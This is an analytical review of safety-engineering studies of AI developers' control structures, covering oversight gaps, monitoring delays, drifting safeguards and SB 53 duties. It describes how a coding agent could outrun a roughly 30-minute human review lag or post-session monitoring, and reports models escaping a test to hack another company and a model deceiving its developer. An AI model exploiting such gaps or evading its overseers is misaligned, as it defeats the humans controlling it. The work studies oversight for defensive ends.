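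Some of these are the cases that people worried about advanced AI most want to understand. For instance, if a system modifies its own training, part of the controlled process is changing that process, and a controller's beliefs about it may be out of date almost immediately. If there is no single controller, the analyst can't fill in the diagram's top box.

Barrett and colleagues call it an open question whether the framework applies to AI far more capable than people. One reason for hope, they say, is that a chief executive uses layers of control to control an organisation of thousands of people that is collectively much more intelligent than the executive. They concede that AI may differ in speed, in how hard it pursues its objectives, and in the scale on which it could deceive. Another difference is that employees have separate interests and sometimes report each other, and an executive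 may not be able to count on that from many copies of one model.

If nobody could control such an AI, there would be no effective control structure to draw. The authors think trying to draw one could still be worthwhile, since it might persuade designers not to build the system.

### What a reader can learn about oversight

The late shutdown shows how the two scales differ. Mylius's diagram has separate teams, so it can include a security team that wants to stop the agent and can't. Barrett and colleagues have a row for controllers who lack the power to enforce an action, but their loop has a single controller, so nobody else in it could be withholding that power. But their scenario about dependence includes managers who protect a project because their reputations are tied to it. Mylius's four causes don't mention this, and it would be worth adding to an analysis of his company.

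Barrett and colleagues suggest using their prompts on any matching loop in a more detailed diagram. That would work for the security team and the deployment, but less well for the automated part of Mylius's checking layer, because the prompts are written for a human controller.

Neither diagram includes a regulator as a controller, because of where the analysts drew their boundaries. The omission isn't evidence that regulators are absent or powerless. Mylius's diagram also doesn't establish that any particular company has the teams he draws. His analysis does suggest what an overseer might want to know, such as how long a real company takes to stop the agent after detecting a problem, and who can overrule the security team. It can't show whether the law entitles an overseer to the answers, or whether anyone outside the company could order the shutdown.

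In the single loop, higher authorities matter only through the limits they give the controller. Barrett and colleagues describe several ways those limits could be missing or useless. AI may develop faster than regulators can respond, the rules may be too vague for a company to apply, or governments may disagree about what level of risk is acceptable. They add that Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about combining several parties' rankings into one, suggests there may be no fair way to settle such disagreements.

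An odd number of governments can reach a consistent ranking by majority vote if they only have to choose one threshold on a scale and each likes a threshold less the further it is from its own favourite. Arrow's theorem becomes an obstacle again when they must settle several issues at once. Barrett and colleagues also mention that the parties know different things about AI's abilities and risks, a difficulty that remains even with a single threshold.

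Their diagram has no feedback from the controller to these higher authorities. If a safety constraint is missing, a reader can't tell from the loop whether the regulator knew about the danger and lacked the power to act, knew and chose not to act, or never found out.

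## Carlucci and colleagues (2026): a developer's controls rebuilt from public documents

Aurelio Carlucci, Sean Fillingham, James Walpole and Jakub Kryś described the control structure of a generic frontier developer, because no real one publishes a description of its own. They wanted to stay closer to real developers than Mylius, who analysed a hypothetical company, or Barrett and colleagues, who tried their prompts on an invented intelligence agency. Carlucci and colleagues combined what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published about their own safeguards with relevant law. Where these sources didn't identify who takes an action, or how that person learns whether it worked, they left the entry blank and counted the gap as a finding.

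Carlucci and colleagues analysed a case of internal deployment in which a company's own engineers use an AI agent to write and change code. They chose it because the agent can alter the company's codebase and infrastructure, and possibly the systems that train and test AI models. They define loss of control in this setting as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or stop the changes AI makes in time to prevent serious harm. By this definition, a company has lost control if it needs a week to undo a change that will cause serious harm tomorrow. Ordinary software bugs count only if they plausibly contribute to such a state.

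The paper gives no probabilities. Analysts who estimate the risk of cyberattacks have a standard catalogue of attack steps and decades of records, but loss of control has no agreed list of steps and no past catastrophes. Tests of what a model is inclined to do are also immature. The paper does not rank its hazards either, because a ranking drawn from public documents would look more precise than it was. This is honest, but it leaves a regulator with a long list and no advice on where to start.

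### Gaps in the public record

The main tool is STECA, which Fleming (2015) devised in *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development* for systems that exist only on paper. The analyst starts with a concept of operations, an early document on who will run a planned system, what they may do and what information they will receive, then turns it into control loops and looks for gaps. Fleming demonstrated the method on a concept that the United States Federal Aviation Administration was developing. One aim, according to *Integrating Systems Safety into Systems Engineering during Concept Development* (Fleming, 2015), is to find undocumented assumptions while a design is still easy to change.

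Carlucci and colleagues apply STECA to companies that are already operating, so when a developer's public documents show no controller for some action, the company may have settled the matter years ago and kept it private. In an aviation concept, a missing controller probably means the designers haven't chosen one yet.

To separate promises from practice, Carlucci and colleagues sorted their sources into four tiers and analysed them in two passes. Tier 1 contains the developers' safety frameworks, risk reports and system cards (documents a company publishes about a model's tests and risks). Tier 2 contains laws in force: California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act with its Code of Practice. It excludes proposed laws because they don't yet constrain anyone. Tier 3 contains research on monitoring, agents' behaviour and working practices at developers. Tier 4 contains investigative journalism,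 whistleblowers' accounts and websites that track companies' integrity.

In pass 1, the analysts build the control structure from Tiers 1 and 2 only and label each element as explicit, implicit or absent. An element is implicit if something else requires it. For example, a filter that blocks forbidden commands must have access to the commands, even if nobody has written that down. The analysts then list what would have to be true for the structure to make sense.

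Pass 2 checks each requirement on that list against Tiers 3 and 4 and marks it "evidenced", "violated" or "unknown". Each "unknown" becomes a disclosure request to the company. A whistleblower can therefore show that a company breaks its own rule, but cannot add a rule to the model.

The one exception to recording gaps is a practice so common in the industry that nobody would take silence about it to mean the developer doesn't follow it. Carlucci and colleagues assume the developer follows such a practice and ask only who configures and audits it. This prevents silly findings, but it gives the analysts some discretion over what counts as a gap.

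The published findings come almost entirely from Pass 1. Carlucci and colleagues explain the three verdicts but don't report how many requirements received each, so readers can't tell how often the outside evidence confirmed or contradicted a requirement.

### Fifteen controllers and 21 links

The resulting model has 15 active controllers. Six are people or teams, such as the human code reviewers and an executive-level safety officer. Four are infrastructure, such as access controls and sandboxes (sealed-off environments where an agent runs). The other five are AI systems, like the agent they help to control. They monitor the agent, filter the alerts, block risky actions or review code. The authors warn that an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI whose code it reads.

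There are nine controlled processes. Three are the agent in different settings: ordinary coding, autonomous runs lasting hours or a day, and a research set-up in which parallel agents share findings. The rest include the shared codebase, sensitive resources such as model weights, and the company's decisions about deployment.

A table of 21 control relationships connects them. Eight rows, in condensed wording, give the flavour:

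| Row | Controller | Control action | Controlled process | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-02 | Absent | Maintain the policy on which sensitive resources the model may reach | The model's access | Absent |
| T-03 | Absent | Assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, and write the summaries SB 53 requires | Governance decisions | Absent |
| T-06 | Human audit team | Review a minority of flagged cases by hand | Flagged cases | Filtered alerts, about 30 minutes after the interaction |
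| T-12 | Command filter | Allow commands on a permitted list and send others to a person | The agent's commands | Each command, checked against the list |
| T-19 | Executive safety officer | "Authorise or restrict" capability levels, training intensity and deployment scope | Governance decisions | Absent |
| T-20 | Executive safety officer | Authorise temporary internal deployment before a full audit | Deployment decision | Absent |
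| T-21 | Absent | Pause, restrict or reroute use of the model if confidence in it falls | Deployment decision | Absent |
| T-22 | Absent | Report safety incidents to the regulator | Report to the regulator | The incident itself |

Pass 1 produced about 50 points where the structure was incomplete or inconsistent. Developers publish a good deal about machinery like the command filter, and most of the points there are about whether quantities are adequate, such as whether human reviewers can keep up with the volume of code. Developers publish much less about who sets policy and who coordinates the people lower in the structure.

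Row T-22 fits awkwardly in a table of control actions because an incident report is feedback to a controller outside the company. The row also lacks a sender for the report.

### Unnamed executors, unnamed authors and a missing brake

Carlucci and colleagues group the governance findings into three gaps. The clearest is that four control actions (T-02, T-03, T-21 and T-22) have no named executor. They stress that "absent" means nobody is publicly named, and that the company may well have someone doing the job. For example, eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for success) in August 2026. This was a training run, not a deployed agent, but somebody at OpenAI clearly had the authority to stop it.

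Still, an unnamed controller is an obstacle for an outsider. An auditor who doesn't know who may pause a model can't ask what that person sees, whether they answer to the managers who want the model running, or who takes over when they are on holiday.

Developers describe four mechanisms that limit the agent: access controls, a list of permitted commands, sandboxes, and automated tests that flag code changes affecting security. They don't identify who writes the rules that these mechanisms enforce. Suppose an engineer asks every week to add a command to the permitted list, because waiting for approvals is slowing a project. Each request is reasonable, but after a year the agent has 52 new commands, and some of them in combination may allow things that nobody would have approved. Code reviewers see one change at a time, so nobody reviews the whole list unless someone is responsible for it.

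Carlucci and colleagues also report that the safety officer can widen a deployment by letting staff use a model before its full audit (T-20), but that no named counterpart has authority to narrow one. Their table contradicts the second claim as worded, because T-19 gives the same officer power to restrict deployment scope.

A narrower version of the finding still holds. T-19 concerns scaling decisions, which a company would normally make before a model is in use. T-21 concerns pulling back a model that staff already rely on, and that row has no controller. Suspending the model is also missing from the incident responses that Carlucci and colleagues found in public documents, which are reversing the damage, adding security patches or monitoring, changing the training, feeding the incident into research, and making a public statement. The empty feedback column in T-19 may be more worrying,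 though, since an officer with the power to restrict a model can't use that power well without learning when restriction is needed.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, fills some of these gaps. The company's experts draft a risk report, other staff write a critique, and both documents go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the final decision on the assessment and on any deployment plans that depend on it. This gives the officer a feedback channel and gives at least part of T-03 an owner. Carlucci and colleagues worked from version 3.0. Anthropic's log of later changes lists a revision to how it uses internal feedback but no new decision-makers, so version 3.0 probably already included both roles. The policy is vaguer about pausing. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, but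 doesn't name who would give the order.

The paper also omits the documents in which companies explain how they comply with SB 53, which are the obvious sources for the rows about legal duties. Anthropic introduced a separate Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before the law took effect in January 2026, and described the scaling policy as voluntary. OpenAI (2026) published its equivalent on 28 May.

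OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* would not have changed the result for T-22. OpenAI describes teams that investigate incidents and commits to reporting to the authorities by the legal deadline, but doesn't identify who decides that an incident is reportable or who sends the report. For compliance with the Californian law, it names a legal entity, OpenAI OpCo LLC. That entity can be sued, but an analyst needs a named person or role to trace what the decision-maker believed at a given time and who had informed them.

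### What SB 53 requires, and of whom

SB 53 places duties on frontier developers, and heavier duties only on large frontier developers, according to the enacted text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

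| Duty | Who | Recipient and deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework, follow it and review it yearly | Large frontier developers | The public; material changes within 30 days, with reasons |
| Summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | California's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
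| Report a critical safety incident | Any frontier developer | The same office, within 15 days of discovery |
| Disclose an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Any frontier developer | A suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering the danger |
| Publish basic information about a new model | Any frontier developer; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | The public, at or before release |

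Row T-22 needs a slight correction. Carlucci and colleagues describe one report to the regulator with two deadlines, but the 24-hour disclosure goes to whichever authority is appropriate for the emergency, so a company may need two people ready to send different messages. The schedule in T-03 is also looser than "quarterly" suggests.

The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

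Carlucci and colleagues consider losing human control over the company's own code to be the loss most distinctive of internal deployment. Over a year, an agent could fill the codebase with changes that nobody can properly audit or undo, without hurting or deceiving anyone. By their definition the company may have lost control, yet it would have no incident to report. The duties that cover this case are those behind T-03, which require a large developer to explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use and to send summaries of its assessments to the state. T-03 is therefore the one to fill first of the two blank rows that rest on the statute.

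SB 53 doesn't require a company to fill either one publicly. The framework must describe how the developer sets up internal governance to carry out its processes, but the statute doesn't list names or job titles among the required contents. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill sets no particular standard for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks.

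Outsiders can't learn from the filings who at a company sends them, either. Developers submit incident reports and internal-use summaries through a confidential portal, and both are exempt from public records requests. Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal, according to Cal OES's page on the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Officials may pass incident reports to the legislature and the governor, but CalMatters (2025) noted that trade secrets may be redacted even from those copies. From January 2027, Cal OES must also produce an annual report with anonymised totals. The state may therefore learn who at a company sends these reports, so "absent" in the table describes only what a citizen or an academic can see.

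The statute authorizes the office to receive, review and pass on incident reports, but the reporting provisions give it no power to stop a model. The office would therefore appear mainly as a recipient of feedback in a diagram with a boundary wide enough to include it.

### A stop command that arrives too late

For STPA, the authors drew the same company again in a much smaller diagram. It has three controllers above one codebase, and they analysed seven control actions:

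| Controller | What it acts on | Control actions | One way to be unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and security oversight | The agent | Stop a running copy; replace its output with a trusted model's | Stops the copy after it has already produced harmful output |
| Software engineer | The agent | Stop a running copy; give instructions in chat; change its permissions | Leaves the agent with more permissions than its task needs |
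| AI coding agent | The codebase and the machines it runs on | Write code; run commands | Goes on writing code after the engineer has cancelled the task |

The example Carlucci and colleagues discuss most is the oversight team stopping an agent too late. They list four possible causes. The team may recognise the danger, but the company's decision procedure takes too long. The warning may sit in a queue or be buried among routine alerts. Automated systems may also have already picked up the harmful output, in which case stopping the agent doesn't undo anything.

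Mylius had also described a late shutdown, caused largely by managers who wanted to finish some research. In Carlucci and colleagues' version, the shutdown can be late even if nobody is reluctant to shut the system down, because the monitoring has a built-in delay. They estimate about 30 minutes between an interaction and human review, based on an OpenAI account of how it monitors its coding agents.

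They give no figure for how fast an agent works, so any count needs an assumption. Suppose the agent takes one action, such as editing a file or running a command, every ten seconds:

- 30 minutes is 1,800 seconds, so one agent takes 180 actions before a person looks at the first.
- Ten agents working in parallel on the same faulty instruction take 1,800.
- If an agent acts every two seconds instead, one agent alone takes 900.

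These numbers assume that the agent keeps working while the alert waits, which would be true if each exchange in a long task counts as its own interaction. Elsewhere, Carlucci and colleagues describe monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI as starting after a session ends, which would make the delay longer. If an agent does something harmful one hour into a six-hour session, then at one action every ten seconds it takes 1,800 more actions before the session ends and the half hour begins. By the time the oversight team sends its stop command, the agent is no longer running. An order to reverse the changes would be useful at that point, but it isn't among the seven control actions.

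Most of those actions would be harmless, since an agent spends much of its time reading files. Sandboxes, the permitted list and automated blocking also act immediately, so the delay in human review matters only for actions that they let through. A company could reduce the exposure by requiring a person to approve any hard-to-reverse action beforehand.

Carlucci and colleagues propose that when the agent works faster than its overseers can follow, the system should slow it down or hold its output back until they catch up. They don't estimate how much this would delay work. If the company holds every code change until a reviewer could have seen the alerts, each change waits at least half an hour, and engineers who use agents for speed will press for exceptions. Holding back only the changes to security, monitoring or training code would cause less delay but give less protection.

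Carlucci and colleagues describe the underlying hazard as the agent's speed exceeding the delay of its oversight, which compares a rate with a length of time. Mylius's leak scenario compares the time a stop takes with the time the harm takes, which is easier to check. A company can measure the time to stop in a drill, but it has to guess the time to harm, which varies widely. A leaked password may do damage within seconds, while a subtle flaw in a test may take months to matter.

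Carlucci and colleagues partly automated the analysis behind the late stop. A language model generated about 250 loss scenarios, which they say they verified, and another copy of the model sorted them into the paper's 35 general types. They warn that this may have skewed which scenarios they considered. They also don't connect the late stop to one of their eight hazards, which is about an agent that moves faster than its overseers.

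### Safeguards that wear down while working as designed

FRAM, the method for studying how ordinary variation adds up, comes from a 2012 book by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel. The analyst breaks the work into functions, notes how much each function's output ordinarily varies, and traces how one function's output becomes an input, a resource or a constraint for another.

Carlucci and colleagues use six functions. Four are daily activities: a developer works with the agent, the agent writes and runs code, the company checks the code and merges it into the codebase, and a monitoring system examines what happened. The other two, computing infrastructure and the company's policies and permissions, are background conditions. In the model, the merge decision draws on four of the other functions. The developer has endorsed the code, the agent has explained it, a policy determines how much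 review it needs, and the monitor is supposed to contribute a risk score. Because monitoring happens afterwards, that score may arrive when the code has already been merged.

Carlucci and colleagues derive four patterns. In the one they call correlated control drift, busy teams loosen several safeguards for the same reasons. Staff accumulate exceptions to permissions, delete monitoring rules that never seem to catch anything, and review a growing pile of code with the same number of people. If the developer, the code reviewer and the monitor each catch 90 per cent of harmful changes, and miss things independently, one harmful change in 1,000 gets past all three. If each slips to 80 per cent, a decline that no single team might notice, eight in 1,000 get through. Both figures would be higher if the three shared blind spots.

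Another pattern occurs abruptly, when the company upgrades the model overnight but leaves the monitors tuned to the old one. The monitors' thresholds are then wrong even though nobody has changed them. The same kind of outdated belief could lead a safety officer to approve a model based on last month's test score.

Codebase saturation is slower. The agent writes code, the company merges it, and the agent reads it as context for the next task. If the agent habitually leaves out a certain security check, after some months the surrounding code and the agent's tests leave it out too. New code without the check then looks normal because the agent's earlier code has set the standard.

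In the last pattern, reviewers read the agent's explanation of a change together with the change, and they tend to confirm what the explanation leads them to expect. More time wouldn't necessarily help, because even a careful reviewer has read the explanation. A developer could test this pattern fairly easily by hiding the explanation from half its reviewers and counting the planted faults that each group finds.

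Nobody has run such a test for this paper, and that is the main limit on the FRAM results. Hollnagel's method is meant for work the analyst has watched, but Carlucci and colleagues had only companies' accounts of how the work is supposed to go. They can show that the links needed for drift exist, but not that any developer has drifted. FRAM also assumes that technology is steady and people are variable. They had to set that assumption aside because an AI agent is as variable as a person and much faster. The method also assumes that everyone is doing their best in imperfect conditions, so it doesn't fit an agent trying to defeat its safeguards. They report dropping two candidate patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it was a matter of ordinary software quality.

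The patterns do give regulators something specific to ask for. A published framework can show that a developer reviews code, but detecting drift takes repeated measurements over time. Carlucci and colleagues suggest measuring monitoring coverage, the time from an alert to an intervention, the amount of agent-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of permission exceptions. They would have developers publish rough totals and give an auditor the full data in confidence, because an exact list of unmonitored systems would help an attacker. SB 53 doesn't specifically require such figures.

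### One company at two scales

The two drawings of the company differ in how they handle an alert. In the 21-row table, an AI monitor flags a session, a second AI system filters and summarises the alert, and the human audit team sees it after about half an hour. The team passes it to a group that investigates incidents, which chooses a response. If the right response is to suspend the model, the table has no controller for that action (row T-21).

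The STPA diagram puts all of those people and programs in one box called safety and security oversight, which has a stop command. The blank doesn't appear because the diagram is less detailed. The stop command applies to one running copy of the model, while T-21 concerns the model's use across the company, so the two don't strictly conflict. But a reader who saw only this diagram would assume that somebody has the authority to deal with a dangerous model, and would then ask how fast they act. The table doesn't support that assumption. It also shows that the published half hour ends at the audit team. Passing the case on, investigating it and deciding take additional time, for which the authors cite no figure.

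The analyses also disagree about policy. STECA identified no one in the public documents who maintains the rules on the agent's access, while the FRAM model assigns policies and permissions to the safety team, the leadership, and the platform and security staff. Carlucci and colleagues recommend running STECA first, so that analysts know which parts of the later analyses are guesses. They ran all three in parallel for practical reasons, which probably led to these mismatches.

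The small diagram omits detail as well as gaps. Human review of code has its own row in the table and is central to the FRAM model, yet approving a code change is not among the seven control actions. One of the eight hazards is that the company merges AI-written code without effective checking, but the STPA analysis does not cover approvals that come too early or go to code that should have failed. Carlucci and colleagues also call the engineer a controlled process, but none of the seven actions is directed at the engineer, so the analysis has no controller for an engineer who habitually grants the agent too much access.

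Neither drawing shows the top of the company. The safety officer is a controller in the table, but the board and the safety committees appear only in the description of one controlled process, and the chief executive doesn't appear. At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the final decision on risk with the Responsible Scaling Officer, and if the company's case rests heavily on the claim that competitors pose the same risks anyway, the board and a separate trust must approve too. The chief executive, who is responsible for the company's revenue, is therefore also one of its main safety controllers. The conflict between research speed and security that delayed the shutdown in Mylius's scenario would reach the chief executive, but a model of a generic developer with only a safety officer at the top has no controller who would face it.

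A developer's staff could settle much of this quickly. They could write down who may suspend a model company-wide, then run a drill to time how long the order takes to reach every running copy.

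## A diagram of the whole political economy of frontier AI

The diagrams by Mylius and by Carlucci and colleagues each cover a single company, while *STPA Analysis of Frontier AI as a Sociotechnical System* covers the world economy. The controllers in its diagram include Congress, the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party, sovereign wealth funds and chip factories. The paper uses them to examine how AI will affect jobs, the distribution of power and relations between the United States and China.

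The work is a chapter of an online book that applies systems engineering to institutions such as churches, families and armies. The site gives no date and names no author, only the GitHub account ccabos. *About This Book* calls the book a "personal research and documentation project" that grew out of a series of conversations, but doesn't identify who took part or mention whether anyone used AI to write the text. The chapter therefore has the authority of a personal website. The author rarely cites sources for factual claims, so these need checking elsewhere, though readers can judge the reasoning for themselves.

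The contents give only a rough idea of when the text was written. The author refers to an American AI Safety Institute, which the US government renamed in June 2025, and doesn't mention California's SB 53, which became law that September. Either the text is older than both changes or the author missed them.

### From the global polity down to the citizen

The diagram starts with a "global polity", the diffuse source of legitimacy on which most of the other controllers depend. States come next, and the diagram divides the largest ones into the bodies that issue commands. For the United States, these are Congress, the bureau that runs export controls, the Treasury, the Federal Trade Commission, the AI Safety Institute and the national security agencies. China has the party leadership, the industry ministry and the internet regulator. The European Union has the Commission, which includes the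 AI Office, and the member states. Smaller powers such as the Netherlands and Taiwan form a coalition whose cooperation determines whether the larger states' measures work.

Simplified, the levels look like this:

```
                      GLOBAL POLITY
                            |
   UNITED STATES    CHINA    EUROPEAN UNION    OTHER STATES
                            |
                     CAPITAL MARKETS
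                            |
  OPEN-WEIGHT ----- FRONTIER DEVELOPERS ----- APPLICATION
  DEVELOPERS                |                  COMPANIES
                    COMPUTE SUPPLIERS
                            |
                   INFORMATION PLATFORMS
                            |
     LABOUR MINISTRIES, SCHOOLS, INFORMATION REGULATORS
                            |
             WORKERS, CONSUMERS AND CITIZENS
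```

In the diagram, money flows down from investors to developers, then to cloud companies for computing power, and then to chip makers. Capability flows outward from developers to application companies to the public. Information flows both ways, and political backlash travels upward when the other channels fail.

Height in this drawing partly follows money rather than authority, so a controller's position doesn't reliably show whom it can constrain. Compute suppliers sit below the developers that pay them, yet a cloud company that rations scarce chips can have as much power over a developer as the developer has over it. Labour ministries sit below social media platforms, although the platforms have no authority over them.

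The diagram's placement of open-weight developers works better. These companies, mostly Chinese, publish their models' weights for anyone to download. The author puts them beside the frontier developers because neither group commands the other, but they affect each other through price. A company can't charge much for a closed model if customers can run a nearly equivalent one themselves. The author observes that no government body is responsible for protecting this limit on prices, and that a rule against open weights, written to prevent misuse, could remove it by accident.

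The proposed remedy is to publish the gap between open and closed models and make it a policy goal to keep that gap to 12 months or less. That would keep prices down, but any dangerous ability of a closed model would also reach the public within about a year, in a form that no company or regulator could recall. The author also wants narrow rules against misuse but doesn't explain how they would work once the weights are public.

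The analysis has 14 controllers (about 25 if the sub-units count separately), 26 control actions, 65 unsafe control actions, nine loss scenarios and 22 remedies. The chapter doesn't list the control actions or the unsafe ones, but refers readers to a folder in the project's files. Sixty-five unsafe control actions, or two and a half per control action, is a small number for the world economy, given that Rismani and colleagues found 47 in a single image generator for filmmakers. The author accepts that this is a first pass and that a more detailed second one would find more.

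### A scale for why people obey

The chapter adds something that the other diagrams lack. Each arrow carries a number from 0 to 6 for what gives the claim or command its force. *Justificatory Rungs*, another chapter of the same book, defines the steps:

| Step | Why the recipient accepts it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The sender threatens force or punishment | Coups, threats |
| 1 | The recipient trusts the sender, the tradition or the group | Slogans, scripture |
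| 2 | It follows from rules both sides accept | Mathematical proofs, court reasoning |
| 3 | It survived a test that could have refuted it | Randomised trials |
| 4 | Many tests and methods agree | Meta-analyses, climate assessments |
| 5 | Someone has weighed several methods and their limits | Risk engineering |
| 6 | It survives open debate among the people it affects | Citizens' assemblies, constitutional courts |

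The diagram is meant to explain why some commands arrive but have no effect. For example, a scientist may show data to people who listen only to their own leaders and so don't treat the data as a reason to act. The author also gives each controller two numbers, one for the standard it claims to meet and one for the standard it works by, and treats a wide gap between them as a warning sign.

The scale isn't part of STPA. The site's introduction to the method, *STPA and STAMP*, calls it an extension for social systems, and *Justificatory Rungs* warns that it is "not a generic STPA tool". STPA doesn't rank controllers, whereas the scale openly treats step 6 as better than step 0. STPA can be applied to institutions without the scale, since Leveson and Thomas's handbook has a chapter on organisational and social analysis. Harrington's (2025) MIT master's thesis, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis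 of Sociotechnical Systems*, also covers this.

### Five mismatches, with and without the scale

The author uses the numbers to find five places where the system can't correct itself. The last column of this table restates each one in standard STPA terms.

| Where | The author's finding, with steps on the scale | The same fault without the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Developers write in the language of public ethics (6) but are bound only by their own choice (1) | The company is both the controller and the controlled process |
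| Investors | They do financial checks on developers (3) but learn about capability from benchmarks the developers picked (1) | Feedback comes from the party under examination |
| Labour policy | Statistics and retraining take quarters to years, while new models arrive within months | Delayed feedback and delayed control |
| Incidents | Developers hold the raw evidence (3), and outsiders get the developers' account of it (1) | Filtered feedback |
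| Antitrust | Authorities review mergers (2), while long contracts for computing power concentrate the market (3) | A process model that leaves out contracts |

Most of the findings do not depend on the numbers. An analyst who knew only the four standard steps would still ask what investors see and how old the labour ministry's information is, and would reach the same conclusions.

The numbers are confusing in some places. A benchmark is a test, so it belongs at step 3 whoever chose it, but the author's concern is that an interested party chose it, and the scale doesn't account for independence. The antitrust case is odder because the author labels it an institution extending its own standard into a field where that standard doesn't belong, yet the complaint is that antitrust authorities fail to reach into the market for computing power at all. The labour finding doesn't match any of the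 author's three patterns because its problem is timing.

The scale is most useful for safety frameworks. A reader may trust a framework as though it were law because it sounds like law, and comparing the claimed standard with the working one quickly reveals this mistake. The scale could also help inside a company. In Mylius's late shutdown, it would suggest that a more detailed report from the security team won't help if evidence doesn't sway the research leaders.

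Some of the factual claims are too strong. The author writes that investors cannot check developers' claims about capability, but later names independent benchmarks and academic criticism as channels that work in the United States. Investors can also hire testers. The claim holds best for models that nobody outside the company has used. The author also describes automation running in workplaces within weeks of a model's release, but gives no data on adoption. If firms take years to reorganise their work, the labour ministry has more time than the chapter allows.

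### From a compute contract to a remedy

The nine loss scenarios include one in which safety frameworks become ceremonial, one in which retraining comes too late for displaced workers, and one in which a regional crisis sets off a war over chip factories. The scenario about contracts for computing power shows how the author derives a remedy from a fault. The numbers below are invented because the chapter gives none.

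Suppose suppliers will add 100 units of the best computing capacity next year. In January a cloud company promises 35 units to one frontier developer for five years. Other contracts commit 30 more units in April and 20 in July. In September a start-up needs 20 units, finds only 15 left and gives up. Nobody has bought a company, so no merger review takes place, and each contract looks like ordinary business. If an antitrust authority notices the following January and spends three years building a case, the first contract will have one year left and the start-up will have closed long before.

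In STPA terms, the loss is that a few firms keep most of the gains from AI, and the hazard is a market that newcomers can't enter. The unsafe control action is that the authority doesn't intervene, or intervenes years too late. The author attributes this to the authority's process model, which includes mergers, prices and the behaviour of dominant firms but not contracts for future capacity.

One remedy is to make suppliers reserve part of their best capacity for customers other than the frontier developers. With a quarter reserved, the frontier developers could have taken only 75 units, so the July contract would have been limited to 10 and the start-up would have got its 20. The rule applies when the parties sign, so nobody has to prove first that the market has closed. Other proposed remedies are a fast review of long contracts during jumps in AI capability and a merger law that covers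 contracts.

The author also lists "conduct cases" among antitrust authorities' existing tools, and these can reach exclusive contracts that shut out rivals. If so, the trouble is mainly that such cases are slow. The author denies this, calling for a different legal mandate rather than faster enforcement, but then proposes the fast review. The timetable is also hard to reconcile with the diagnosis. The fast review comes in the last of four phases, between months 60 and 144, unless some authority adopts it earlier. By month 60, the five-year contract in the example would have run out.

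The chapter also doesn't test whether the remedy creates new hazards. Reserving capacity for newcomers would give more companies the means to train powerful models, and any safety regulator would have more to watch. An analyst could add the reservation rule to the diagram as a new control action and apply STPA's four questions to it.

The author is more careful about values, and accepts that the method can't settle whether concentrated ownership is a loss. Readers who don't regard it as one will see no reason for the remedy.

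### Who can enforce a safety framework

The author writes that frontier developers' safety frameworks have "no external party with standing to enforce" them and no court that could hear a complaint. That stopped being true in California in January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. A large frontier developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

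A single maximum penalty is only 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold. The developer still writes the framework and can weaken it later. Because the company is penalised for breaking its own promises, a cautious lawyer would advise it to promise less. The author's description also still fits voluntary policies well, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

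In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, an AI safety law it had opposed, after its own models escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI may have violated the law by not publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

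Attorney General Rob Bonta went further and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice press release *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In STPA terms, a subpoena is a control action that compels feedback. It lets an investigator get records that a developer left out of its public account, which partly answers the author's point about filtered incidents.

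In November Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and so misled and endangered the public (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). His accusations include deceptive safety claims and creating a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). Public nuisance is a much older doctrine than SB 53 and doesn't depend on a company having a safety framework. The author's claim was therefore probably too strong even before 2026, although we don't yet know whether a court will apply the doctrine to how a company tests its models.

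The author's diagram includes none of these Californian officials. Its six American controllers are all federal, and it leaves out courts at every level. The missing states are a serious omission, because they have written much of the American law on frontier AI. New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on safety frameworks and incident reports, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. The author does suggest that a state attorney general might one day enforce a developer's public mission, but the diagram doesn't include one.

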